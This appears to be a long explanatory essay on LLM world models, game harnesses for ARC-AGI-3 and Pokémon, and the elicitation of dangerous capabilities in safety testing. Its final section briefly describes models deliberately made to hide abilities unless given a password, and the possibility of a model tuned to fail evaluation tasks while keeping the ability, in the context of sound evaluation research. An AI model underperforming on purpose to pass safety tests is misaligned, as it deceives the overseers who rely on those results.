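In the most direct comparison, *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten two-player games and records of five games for each. The model wrote a simulator for each game, which software tested against the records. Monte Carlo tree search then chose the moves by playing out 1,000 continuations in the simulator each turn. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, with the same rules and records.

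The table gives the results for the simulator and search across 200 matches, in half of which they moved first. For the last three games, it gives average payoffs instead. A player that fails to produce a legal move forfeits. The researchers invented the games marked with an asterisk.

| Game | Result for simulator and search | Gemini's forfeits |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
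| Connect Four | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe* | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalised chess* | 200 wins | 189 |
| Quadranto* | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War* | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |
| Bargaining | 8.9 to 3.3 going first, 8.8 to 4.7 going second | 1 |
| Leduc poker | −0.03 going first, +1.55 going second | 0 |
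| Gin rummy | +120.5 going first, +123.0 going second | 199 |

Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe give the clearest evidence of better play, because Gemini almost never forfeited those games. The results in backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy show little except that Gemini failed to produce legal moves. The game server did not list the legal moves, and Gemini lost all 200 backgammon games this way, which suggests that the required notation may also have been a problem. Gemini would have been a stronger opponent if it could have checked its moves against a list.

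The simulators for the five games without hidden information were easy to write. Generalised chess took about five calls to the model, and the resulting program predicted all 10,000 test transitions correctly. Gin rummy was the exception among all ten games. After 500 calls, its program still predicted only about three-quarters of its test transitions correctly, probably because the scoring has many stages. It beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited, and on average it lost to a player that chose random legal moves.

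Lehrach and colleagues also played their agent against the same search running on the true rules. They describe the two as similarly good in the games without hidden information. Their detailed results for backgammon don't fit that description, since the agent lost 185 of 200 games even though its program had predicted 99.9% of test transitions. Either a rare error mattered a lot or the two players differed in some other way. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) also distinguishes predicting accurately from being good enough to play with. In its small replication, using the simulator with search won 29 games to 1 in Connect Four against the same model choosing moves directly, and all the experiments together cost about $2.

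### Hidden cards

In five of the ten games, players can't see everything, so they don't know which state the search should start from. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second function that generates a possible history of the game consistent with what the player has seen. In a three-card game with a jack, a queen and a king, if the player holds the king, the search would sometimes start with the queen in the opponent's hand and sometimes with the jack. Software can test the generated history by running it through the simulator and checking that it reproduces the player's observations.

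A guess that passes this test is possible but not necessarily likely. If the opponent has just raised the bet, a strong card may be more probable, but the function is not guaranteed to reflect that.

The simulators in the table also had an advantage because the training records showed the hidden cards. When the researchers removed this information, they could only test whether the simulator and the guessing function together reproduced what a player saw, so errors in one could cancel out errors in the other. The share of test observations reproduced fell from 100% to 67% in Bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy. The agent still won 140 of 200 games of Quadranto against Gemini, so even a flawed model of the hidden state could be useful.

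### Games without instructions

DeepMind's system started from written rules, but the agent in Rodionov (2026), *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had to work out the rules of small turn-based games by playing them. It kept a Python model of each game and checked whether replaying its past actions in the model reproduced every recorded screen, cell by cell. It was repeatedly prompted to replace special cases with general rules. When it carried out a plan, a program compared each new screen with the predicted one and stopped the plan at the first difference.

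With GPT-5.5, the agent finished 15 of 25 public games but failed almost completely at others. In one game, it took 1,586 actions without solving the first level. Rodionov suspects that the agent commits too early to a wrong model and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. Replay can't prevent this, because a program can reproduce the past perfectly and still be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried.

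*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) then tested how much the program itself contributed by comparing four versions of the agent on the same games. The first only had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify it, and the fourth also had to test it by replay.

Requiring a program changed the score by −0.6, +4.1, −7.7 and −2.8 points out of 100 across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The full version, which added both simplification and testing, scored best every time but used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as the version with only a description in words. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, even the agent with only a description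 completed every level.

The study shows only that a capable agent may not benefit from having to maintain a complete simulator. It isn't evidence that words work as well as code, because all four agents could run Python, and the simplest one could write a short simulation whenever it needed one. Each agent played each game only once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public, so both may have seen the games in training.

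### Worlds that are hard to put into code

Everything in these games has an exact value that a program can store and a test can compare. Continuous physics is harder. *Coding World Models with LLMs* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) tested whether small models could write the physics of a cart that has to balance a pole. One program from Gemma 3 4B used trigonometry in roughly the right places, but its equations were wrong. Fitting its constants to the game compensated for those errors by producing a pole 886 units long and a slightly negative time step. This was an informal test of a very small model, so it is weak evidence about what stronger models can do.

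A real kitchen is different because someone has to decide what the state contains before writing any rules. Guan and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the state of every object and perceived it without error. A program can represent a cup as full or empty, but a camera image doesn't come with those labels. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the rules of a visual world in code, while a trained video model produces the images. The program doesn't have to describe how light falls on the cup, but its rules still depend on which objects and properties the agent chose to include.

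### Does writing a simulator show understanding?

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a simulator of generalised chess that made no errors on the test set, but forfeited 189 of 200 games when it had to choose the moves itself. The simulator arguably shows that Gemini understood the game. The researchers had invented the game, so Gemini couldn't have copied the code from the internet. The program is also much shorter than a list of positions, and it gives the right answer for positions Gemini never saw. It therefore meets Mitchell's requirement that a world model be compressed and able to be run forward. To write it, Gemini had to turn general rules into their exact consequences for each piece.

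The argument against this is that Gemini was given the rules in English. A programmer can translate "a player holding the key may unlock the door" into code without knowing anything about doors, and the same translation would work with made-up words. Testing and repair also help, since a model may reach a correct program by fixing one reported error after another. Guan and colleagues found signs of shallow understanding in GPT-4's rules. GPT-4 had defined a condition for one object being stacked on another, but its rule for picking up an object didn't account for anything on top.

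The forfeits are weaker evidence against understanding than they seem. Someone who can write down the rules of chess may still make illegal moves playing blindfold, because stating the rules and keeping track of the board are different abilities. Conversely, Sawtell-Rickson points out that he can balance the pole after a try or two but couldn't write its equations. He seems to rely on a rough rule that pushing the cart one way makes the pole drift the other way. If that counts as understanding the system, failing to write a correct simulator doesn't show a lack of understanding.

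How much a correct program shows about the model depends on where the program's rules came from. If people supplied them, the program shows that the model can read rules and translate them into code accurately. If the agent had only its own observations, as in Rodionov's games, and the program correctly predicts what happens in situations the agent has never met, the model must have inferred something general about how that world works. One could test this further by changing a rule, so that the study door now needs two keys, and asking the model, before it runs any code, which of its old plans will fail.

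## ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon: one model, different harnesses

The games that Rodionov's agents had to work out by playing are the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has two official scores on the benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games were the same both times, but the harnesses differed, mainly in how much of its own earlier thinking the model could use.

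### Learning a game by playing it

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes games on a 64×64 grid of cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player sees the grid and takes one action, and the game waits while the player decides. The actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers also avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so that players can't guess the rules from general knowledge. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has had to discover earlier.

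There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number taken by people who had never seen the game. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right).$$

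Levels that the model doesn't finish score zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

A model can make a good deal of progress in a game and still get a low score. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each, and a model finishes the first three in 20, 40 and 80 actions and then gets stuck. Its scores on those levels are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, but its game score is only 11%, because slow levels lose most of their credit and later levels count for more.

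Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

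### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

In March 2026, the best official ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model at the benchmark's launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten human players. The revised paper uses roughly the median of the players who finished the level, which is easier to match.

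Alberto lists scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in September on what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness.

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize gives models no code execution or web search by default. In the system prompt, it tells the model little more than that it is playing a game and should win. It also tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes.

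Reasoning models do most of their thinking in private text before they reply. OpenAI found that the harness discarded this text after every action. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, which contained the model's early moves and observations.

Suppose that on turn 12 a model sees a red wall move, considers three explanations and rules out two. It replies with its next move and the note "red wall moves when I push the block". On turn 13 it can read the note but not its reasons for rejecting the other two explanations, so it may reason through those explanations again or use actions to test them.

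OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. The first kept the model's private reasoning between turns, and the second, called compaction, replaced an overlong history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but neither setting contains information about the games. The Decoder compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, while ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private ones.

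### Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize then added a second official condition, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context management that a model's developer designed for it. For Astra, this means compaction and retained reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
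|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize runs each test once, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. The difference between the columns is much too large to be due to chance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter without reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

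The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning can't fully explain the gain. If "none" means that Astra did no private reasoning, the adapter had little to retain, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Compaction may account for much of that, but ARC Prize hasn't tested the two features separately. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps with reasoning switched off it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Comparing the length and content of its notes at each setting would be an easy way to check.

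Astra wrote an explicit world model in its notes. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the player's position, what it is carrying and the direction it is facing. Other notes list which coordinates operate which mechanism and the order in which to extend or shorten the mechanisms. ARC Prize chose these examples. Nobody has tested how much Astra's play depends on the notes, for instance by altering one and seeing whether the next move changes.

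The number of actions Astra took is better evidence that it could predict the effects of its moves. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial and error would have taken more actions, so Astra must have worked out most of the rules quickly and planned with them. It did this without writing a program. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what it observed.

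At Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling with 99.9%. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but isn't claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It still reports results from both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores come from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in the model.

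### What helped Gemini through Pokémon

Pokémon games take much longer than ARC-AGI-3 games. The player explores a large map of towns, roads and caves, solves occasional puzzles and wins battles against other trainers. In May 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in a livestreamed project, Gemini Plays Pokémon, run by the developer Joel Zhang. Google describes the project's scaffold in its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

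| Part of the scaffold | What it supplied | What Gemini still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the game's memory | Facts about the current situation, including on-screen text | Decide what to do with them |
| Map memory | Every explored tile, with the number of visits | Choose where to go |
| Regular clearing | A summary in place of the action history, every 100 turns | Continue from the summary |
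| Pathfinder | A prompt to simulate a path-finding algorithm and check the route against the map | Find the route |
| Boulder puzzle strategist | A prompt explaining the rules of the boulder puzzles in one dungeon | Solve the puzzles |

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google's admission that Gemini struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so the software read the text from the game's memory and put it in the context. The Decoder adds that Gemini received its position and the layout of the map, with a grid drawn over the screenshot. The software thus handled the mapping part of the Zork problem, leaving Gemini to navigate. The instructions told Gemini to explore, and the visit counts made unexplored areas easy to find.

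The pathfinder and the boulder strategist were two more copies of Gemini with specialised prompts. The pathfinder had to work through the search in its own text instead of running a search program, which is much harder than calling the `path` tool imagined earlier for Zork. According to the project's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the developer considered giving Gemini a walkthrough but decided it would be unfair.

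Human knowledge of the game still entered through revisions to the harness. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person read the records of the run and rewrote the harness, so each improvement could respond to a place where Gemini had got stuck. The boulder strategist is the clearest example, because its prompt covers one kind of puzzle. A viewer who saw only the finished game would credit Gemini with some of Zhang's work in diagnosing these problems.

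Claude was playing Pokémon Red on another stream at the time. According to the FAQ, Claude had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked. Comparing the two streams therefore doesn't show which model is better at Pokémon, or even clearly show which received more help. *Research Notes*, written anonymously, tested Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, starting from a basic scaffold by David Hershey of Anthropic. Its author already believed that results depended heavily on the scaffold and tools, but was still surprised on trying it. Google's own test kept the scaffold fixed and changed the Gemini model, which also strongly affected progress.

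### Later runs with fewer ready-made parts

After Blue, Zhang removed the specialists. From Pokémon Yellow Legacy onwards, Gemini had general tools for creating its own helpers, running code and editing a notepad. It finished Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal in November. Without being asked to build particular tools, it wrote a reusable routine for sequences of button presses and kept rewriting a helper for planning battles. In Crystal, it solved a puzzle with several switches by writing a truth table in its notepad that showed which combinations led to which results.

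These runs show that Gemini could build harness parts that a person had previously supplied. They don't show how much the parts helped, because the same game wasn't run without them. Karten and colleagues made that comparison on Pokémon Emerald with three Gemini 3 models. Their minimal harness supplied the screen, a text map of the visible area, the buttons and a generic prompt. It had no helpers and kept no memory between stretches of play.

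In the alternative, Continual Harness, the model regularly reviewed its recent play for problems such as walking in loops or failed tool calls. It then rewrote its instructions, helpers, routines and memory without any human editing, and continued from the same point in the game. The table shows the median share of 31 milestones reached and the cost.

| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
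|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% ($215) | 100% ($130) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% ($30) | 80% ($42) |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20% ($11) | 3% to 13% (similar or higher) |

The Flash figure on the right comes from runs that started with a harness built in an earlier run, and this model's results varied a lot. The strongest model hardly needed the extra machinery to reach the milestones, but using it cut the cost by about 40%. The weakest model did worse with it, presumably because it spent effort on tools and instructions that it couldn't write or use well.

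Karten and colleagues also compared their system with a hand-built expert harness, which included a path-finding program, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. On Pokémon Red and Emerald, the self-written harness closed more than half of the gap in button presses between the minimal harness and the expert one. Most of the remaining gap was in battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

Karten and colleagues cite an earlier finding that frontier models made almost no progress in such games without game-specific scaffolding. Gemini 3 Pro's 98% shows how quickly that changed, though even the minimal harness included a text map that compensated for weak vision. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. This suggests newer models can play without data from the game's memory, but the evidence is a single streamed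 run with no comparison.

Models also get help in Pokémon from having read about these decades-old games in training, so they can draw on walkthrough knowledge even when the harness doesn't supply a walkthrough. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) shows that testing only a familiar game can therefore make a scaffold look unnecessary. The agent already knew the name of its destination in Pokémon Red, but not in the less familiar Pokémon Brown, where it needed its map to discover that the first town had an exit it hadn't tried.

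### Whose success is it?

How much a harness changes a score depends on the model, so no fixed percentage describes its contribution. The adapter added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 61 with reasoning off, whereas Continual Harness lowered Flash-Lite's score by at least seven points. Changing the model can matter just as much, since Astra scored 55 points more than Sol on the Standard harness.

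It is more useful to ask whether each part of the scaffold would help in a game its builder had never seen. Retained reasoning clearly would, because OpenAI developed it for ordinary conversations and coding. A map with visit counts would help in almost any game about exploring a grid, but a programmer has decided in advance that places and visits are worth recording. AriGraph's list of unexplored exits helped in the same way. A prompt that explains the boulders in one dungeon is of little use anywhere else.

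As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that replays recorded human moves. It scores 100% on the public games, although the model contributes nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another deliberately human-designed harness at 95.3% on the same games. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness with memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. The entries may use different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the harnesses alone, but it shows that a public score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

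Adding components doesn't always help. ARC Prize reports that one of the three winning entries in the first stage of its 2026 competition scored best with all its additional components switched off.

ARC Prize's best-known evidence against custom harnesses is weaker than it looks. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games it lists as seen, so the harness helped on one unseen game and not on another. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and choose actions well enough to win when it had a suitable strategy.

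Outside researchers can't easily determine how well harnesses generalise, because only 25 of the games are public and ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), which has a model write programs to explain the games, and *VISTA* (October 2026) both had to use the public games. *VISTA* ran one visual harness with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but with different coding tools and reasoning settings for each model.

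### Why a test may restrict the scaffold

ARC Prize has two good reasons to keep boulder strategists out of its test. It wants to measure how well a model copes with something nobody prepared it for, and if an engineer studies the games and writes the strategy into the harness, the score partly reflects the engineer's work. The restriction also makes it possible to compare models from different companies.

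They do less to justify discarding a model's reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same conditions as far as possible, and its human testers could remember their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI is right that its models had learned to rely on reasoning that the Standard harness discarded. The same interface can disadvantage one model more than another if their developers trained them to keep their reasoning in different ways.

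According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right. The adapter's 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do in these games, and the Standard harness's 62.7% shows how much it can do when it has to choose what to write down.

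The line is hard to apply in practice because outsiders can't see much of what a developer adds. ARC Prize cannot read Astra's retained reasoning, and it acknowledges in its paper that a model might use tools behind the developer's interface. Restricting harnesses also can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of imitation games. ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it. Private games that differ from the public ones reduce this risk but can't eliminate it.

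A test of whether a model could do serious harm needs to allow scaffolds, because someone who wants to misuse the model can add any scaffold that works.

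## Testing for dangerous capabilities: the risk of stopping too early

A language model that fails a task when given only a prompt may succeed once users give it memory, tools and more time. If so, a report that the model "cannot" do the task understates what the deployed system can do and, if the task is dangerous, the risk it poses.

Failing to elicit a capability doesn't prove that nobody else can. In the same July 2025 online discussion of the Zork study that produced the proposal for graph tools, a commenter argued that someone who concludes that LLMs can't model a world may overlook that an LLM with a chain of thought and memory can do so in the domain they care about, and so may underestimate the risk of deploying it.

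The argument shows only that a test may underestimate what a model can do. Scaffolds don't always help. James's elaborate scaffold, for example, didn't get his agents to understand the crank. Testers have to try a scaffold to find out whether it turns a particular failure into a success.

In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do after moderate improvement. First, someone may train the model further if the developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Second, even without access to the weights, many users will try different prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a limit on what they will find. Third, a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the specific tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this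 harder to do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar advice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025. It recommends techniques such as prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise each other. AISI also uses these experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget could achieve.

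These tests also depend on keeping track of a situation. An agent attempting a hacking task has to remember which machines it has already searched, much as a Zork player has to remember where they are. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, older models gained little from longer attempts at hacking tasks because they struggled with state tracking, recovering from failures and long-term planning.

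### What a failed test is worth

The more often a test reveals a capability in models that have it, the more strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks it. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 have a certain dangerous capability. A test with bare prompting reveals the capability in 30 of those 100 and never reports it in a model that lacks it. The other 70 fail the test, as do all 100 models without the capability, so 70 of the 170 models that fail have it. A failure therefore lowers the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to only 41%.

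A better test, with tools and a generous budget, reveals the capability 90% of the time. Only 10 of its 110 failures, or 9%, come from capable models. In general, with a prior probability $p$ and a test that reveals a real capability with probability $r$,

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Repeating the weak test helps only if its failures have different causes. If a capable model's results would be independent across runs, ten failures lower the probability that the tested model is capable to below 3%. But if all ten runs fail because the scaffold deletes the model's notes, the last nine add no information and the probability stays at 41%.

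The prior matters as well. If a model's predecessor almost had the capability, a tester might start with a 90% probability that the model has it. If the model then failed the better test, that probability would still be 47%.

Testers seldom know $r$, because measuring it requires models known to have the capability. Researchers can make such models by training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If researchers then can't bring out the ability without the password, they know their method failed. METR's guidelines suggest using these password-locked models to check an evaluation, and *The Elicitation Game* uses models with hidden capabilities to measure how well different elicitation techniques work. The results are only a rough guide to $r$ for ordinary models, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to bring out than one that an ordinary model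 doesn't show.

### Gains from elicitation up to 2024

Another way to judge a weak test is to measure how much better models do with more help. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys published improvements of this kind and converts them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation $C$ does as well with the improvement as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, the gain is $C'/C$.

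For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no extra training, although each answer took about ten times as much computation.

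When a technique required further training, that training usually cost less than 1% of the original training. Far more people can therefore improve a model than can build one, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Their figures come from other papers' results, mostly on narrow sets of tasks, and it is unclear how much the techniques would improve a model when combined.

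Many of these early gains came from teaching models to use tools or reason in steps. Developers now train models to do both, so the same techniques should add less. METR (2024) found an early sign of this in an experiment with 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training of the raw GPT-4 model raised its success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts and had the model choose among eight actions at each step. These changes raised the rate only to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent.

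A poor set-up can also hide a model's ability. In the same experiment, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates models, cites a 2023 finding that small changes in prompt format could shift the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points.

### Better scaffolds in 2026

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A forum post titled *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR tests models in its own harness instead of in Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR's harness is almost certainly worse.

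METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex with METR's own scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than chance, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

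Other comparisons of good scaffolds also find modest differences. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) surveys results on SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 in one minimal scaffold raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%. With Opus 4.5, a full-featured open scaffold reached 77.6%, and Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%. *Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that added complexity brings diminishing returns.

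*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study, found much larger effects for some models. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software bug were excluded, and by 14 when those runs were counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

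Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. However, he ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have replaced thinking that the model would normally do itself. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gain.

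METR's result is weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter, because both set-ups it compared for each model already let the model act, see the result and try again. A harness that leaves out something the model relies on can have a much larger effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### Larger budgets

A test can also stop too early by cutting off an agent that is still making progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, examined this with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The researchers gave the models far more tokens than usual, summarised the history when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table compares each benchmark's usual token budget, or the top of its usual range, with the larger budget. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench,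 which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
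| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets may still matter on the two software benchmarks, despite the small gains, because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak.

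Some of the gains are larger than a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even if the model didn't identify which one. In half of the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who can't recognise the right answer would benefit less, but an attacker trying to break into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

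Larger token budgets let models complete much longer hacking tasks in AISI's tests. AISI estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier reported that the longest task in the suite was 12 hours. That earlier analysis also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always succeeded on the longest tasks, even with the smaller budget, so the suite is no longer hard enough to show how much a larger budget would help them.

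Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the frontier rose about 60% more steeply when AISI used the larger budget. Testing with a cap that hardly affected older models can therefore miss a growing share of what newer ones can do. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks, and made progress that earlier models could not.

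### Can any failure ever count?

One objection is that people can respond to every failure by saying the capability is "not yet elicited". If no result could count against a capability, testing for it would be pointless. The calculation above partly answers this, since every failure in a good test should lower the estimate. Anyone who refuses to lower it should name the scaffold or budget they expect to make the difference, so that someone can try it.

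METR's guidelines also include a rule for when to stop, based on how easy each failure is to fix. A failure is "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task, such as when a bug cuts off part of the instructions. Testers repair these failures or count the run as a success. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Testers try to remove real failures on a set of practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test. A third kind of failure is a trade-off, where a fix for one task would cause problems on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could make it careless on other tasks. Testers can repair trade-offs in the final test or work on them only in the practice tasks.

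Before the final test, testers must have dealt with all the spurious failures in practice. They must also have addressed every major type of failure, but if new types keep appearing, addressing the five most important is enough. METR described these rules as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

What counts as a real failure can also change. METR's examples include a model struggling to use information from earlier in its context, but AriGraph largely solved this problem for GPT-4 in text games. METR acknowledges that some real failures may occur because nobody has yet done the work to improve the scaffold. A negative result therefore applies only to the scaffolding work done by the time of the test.

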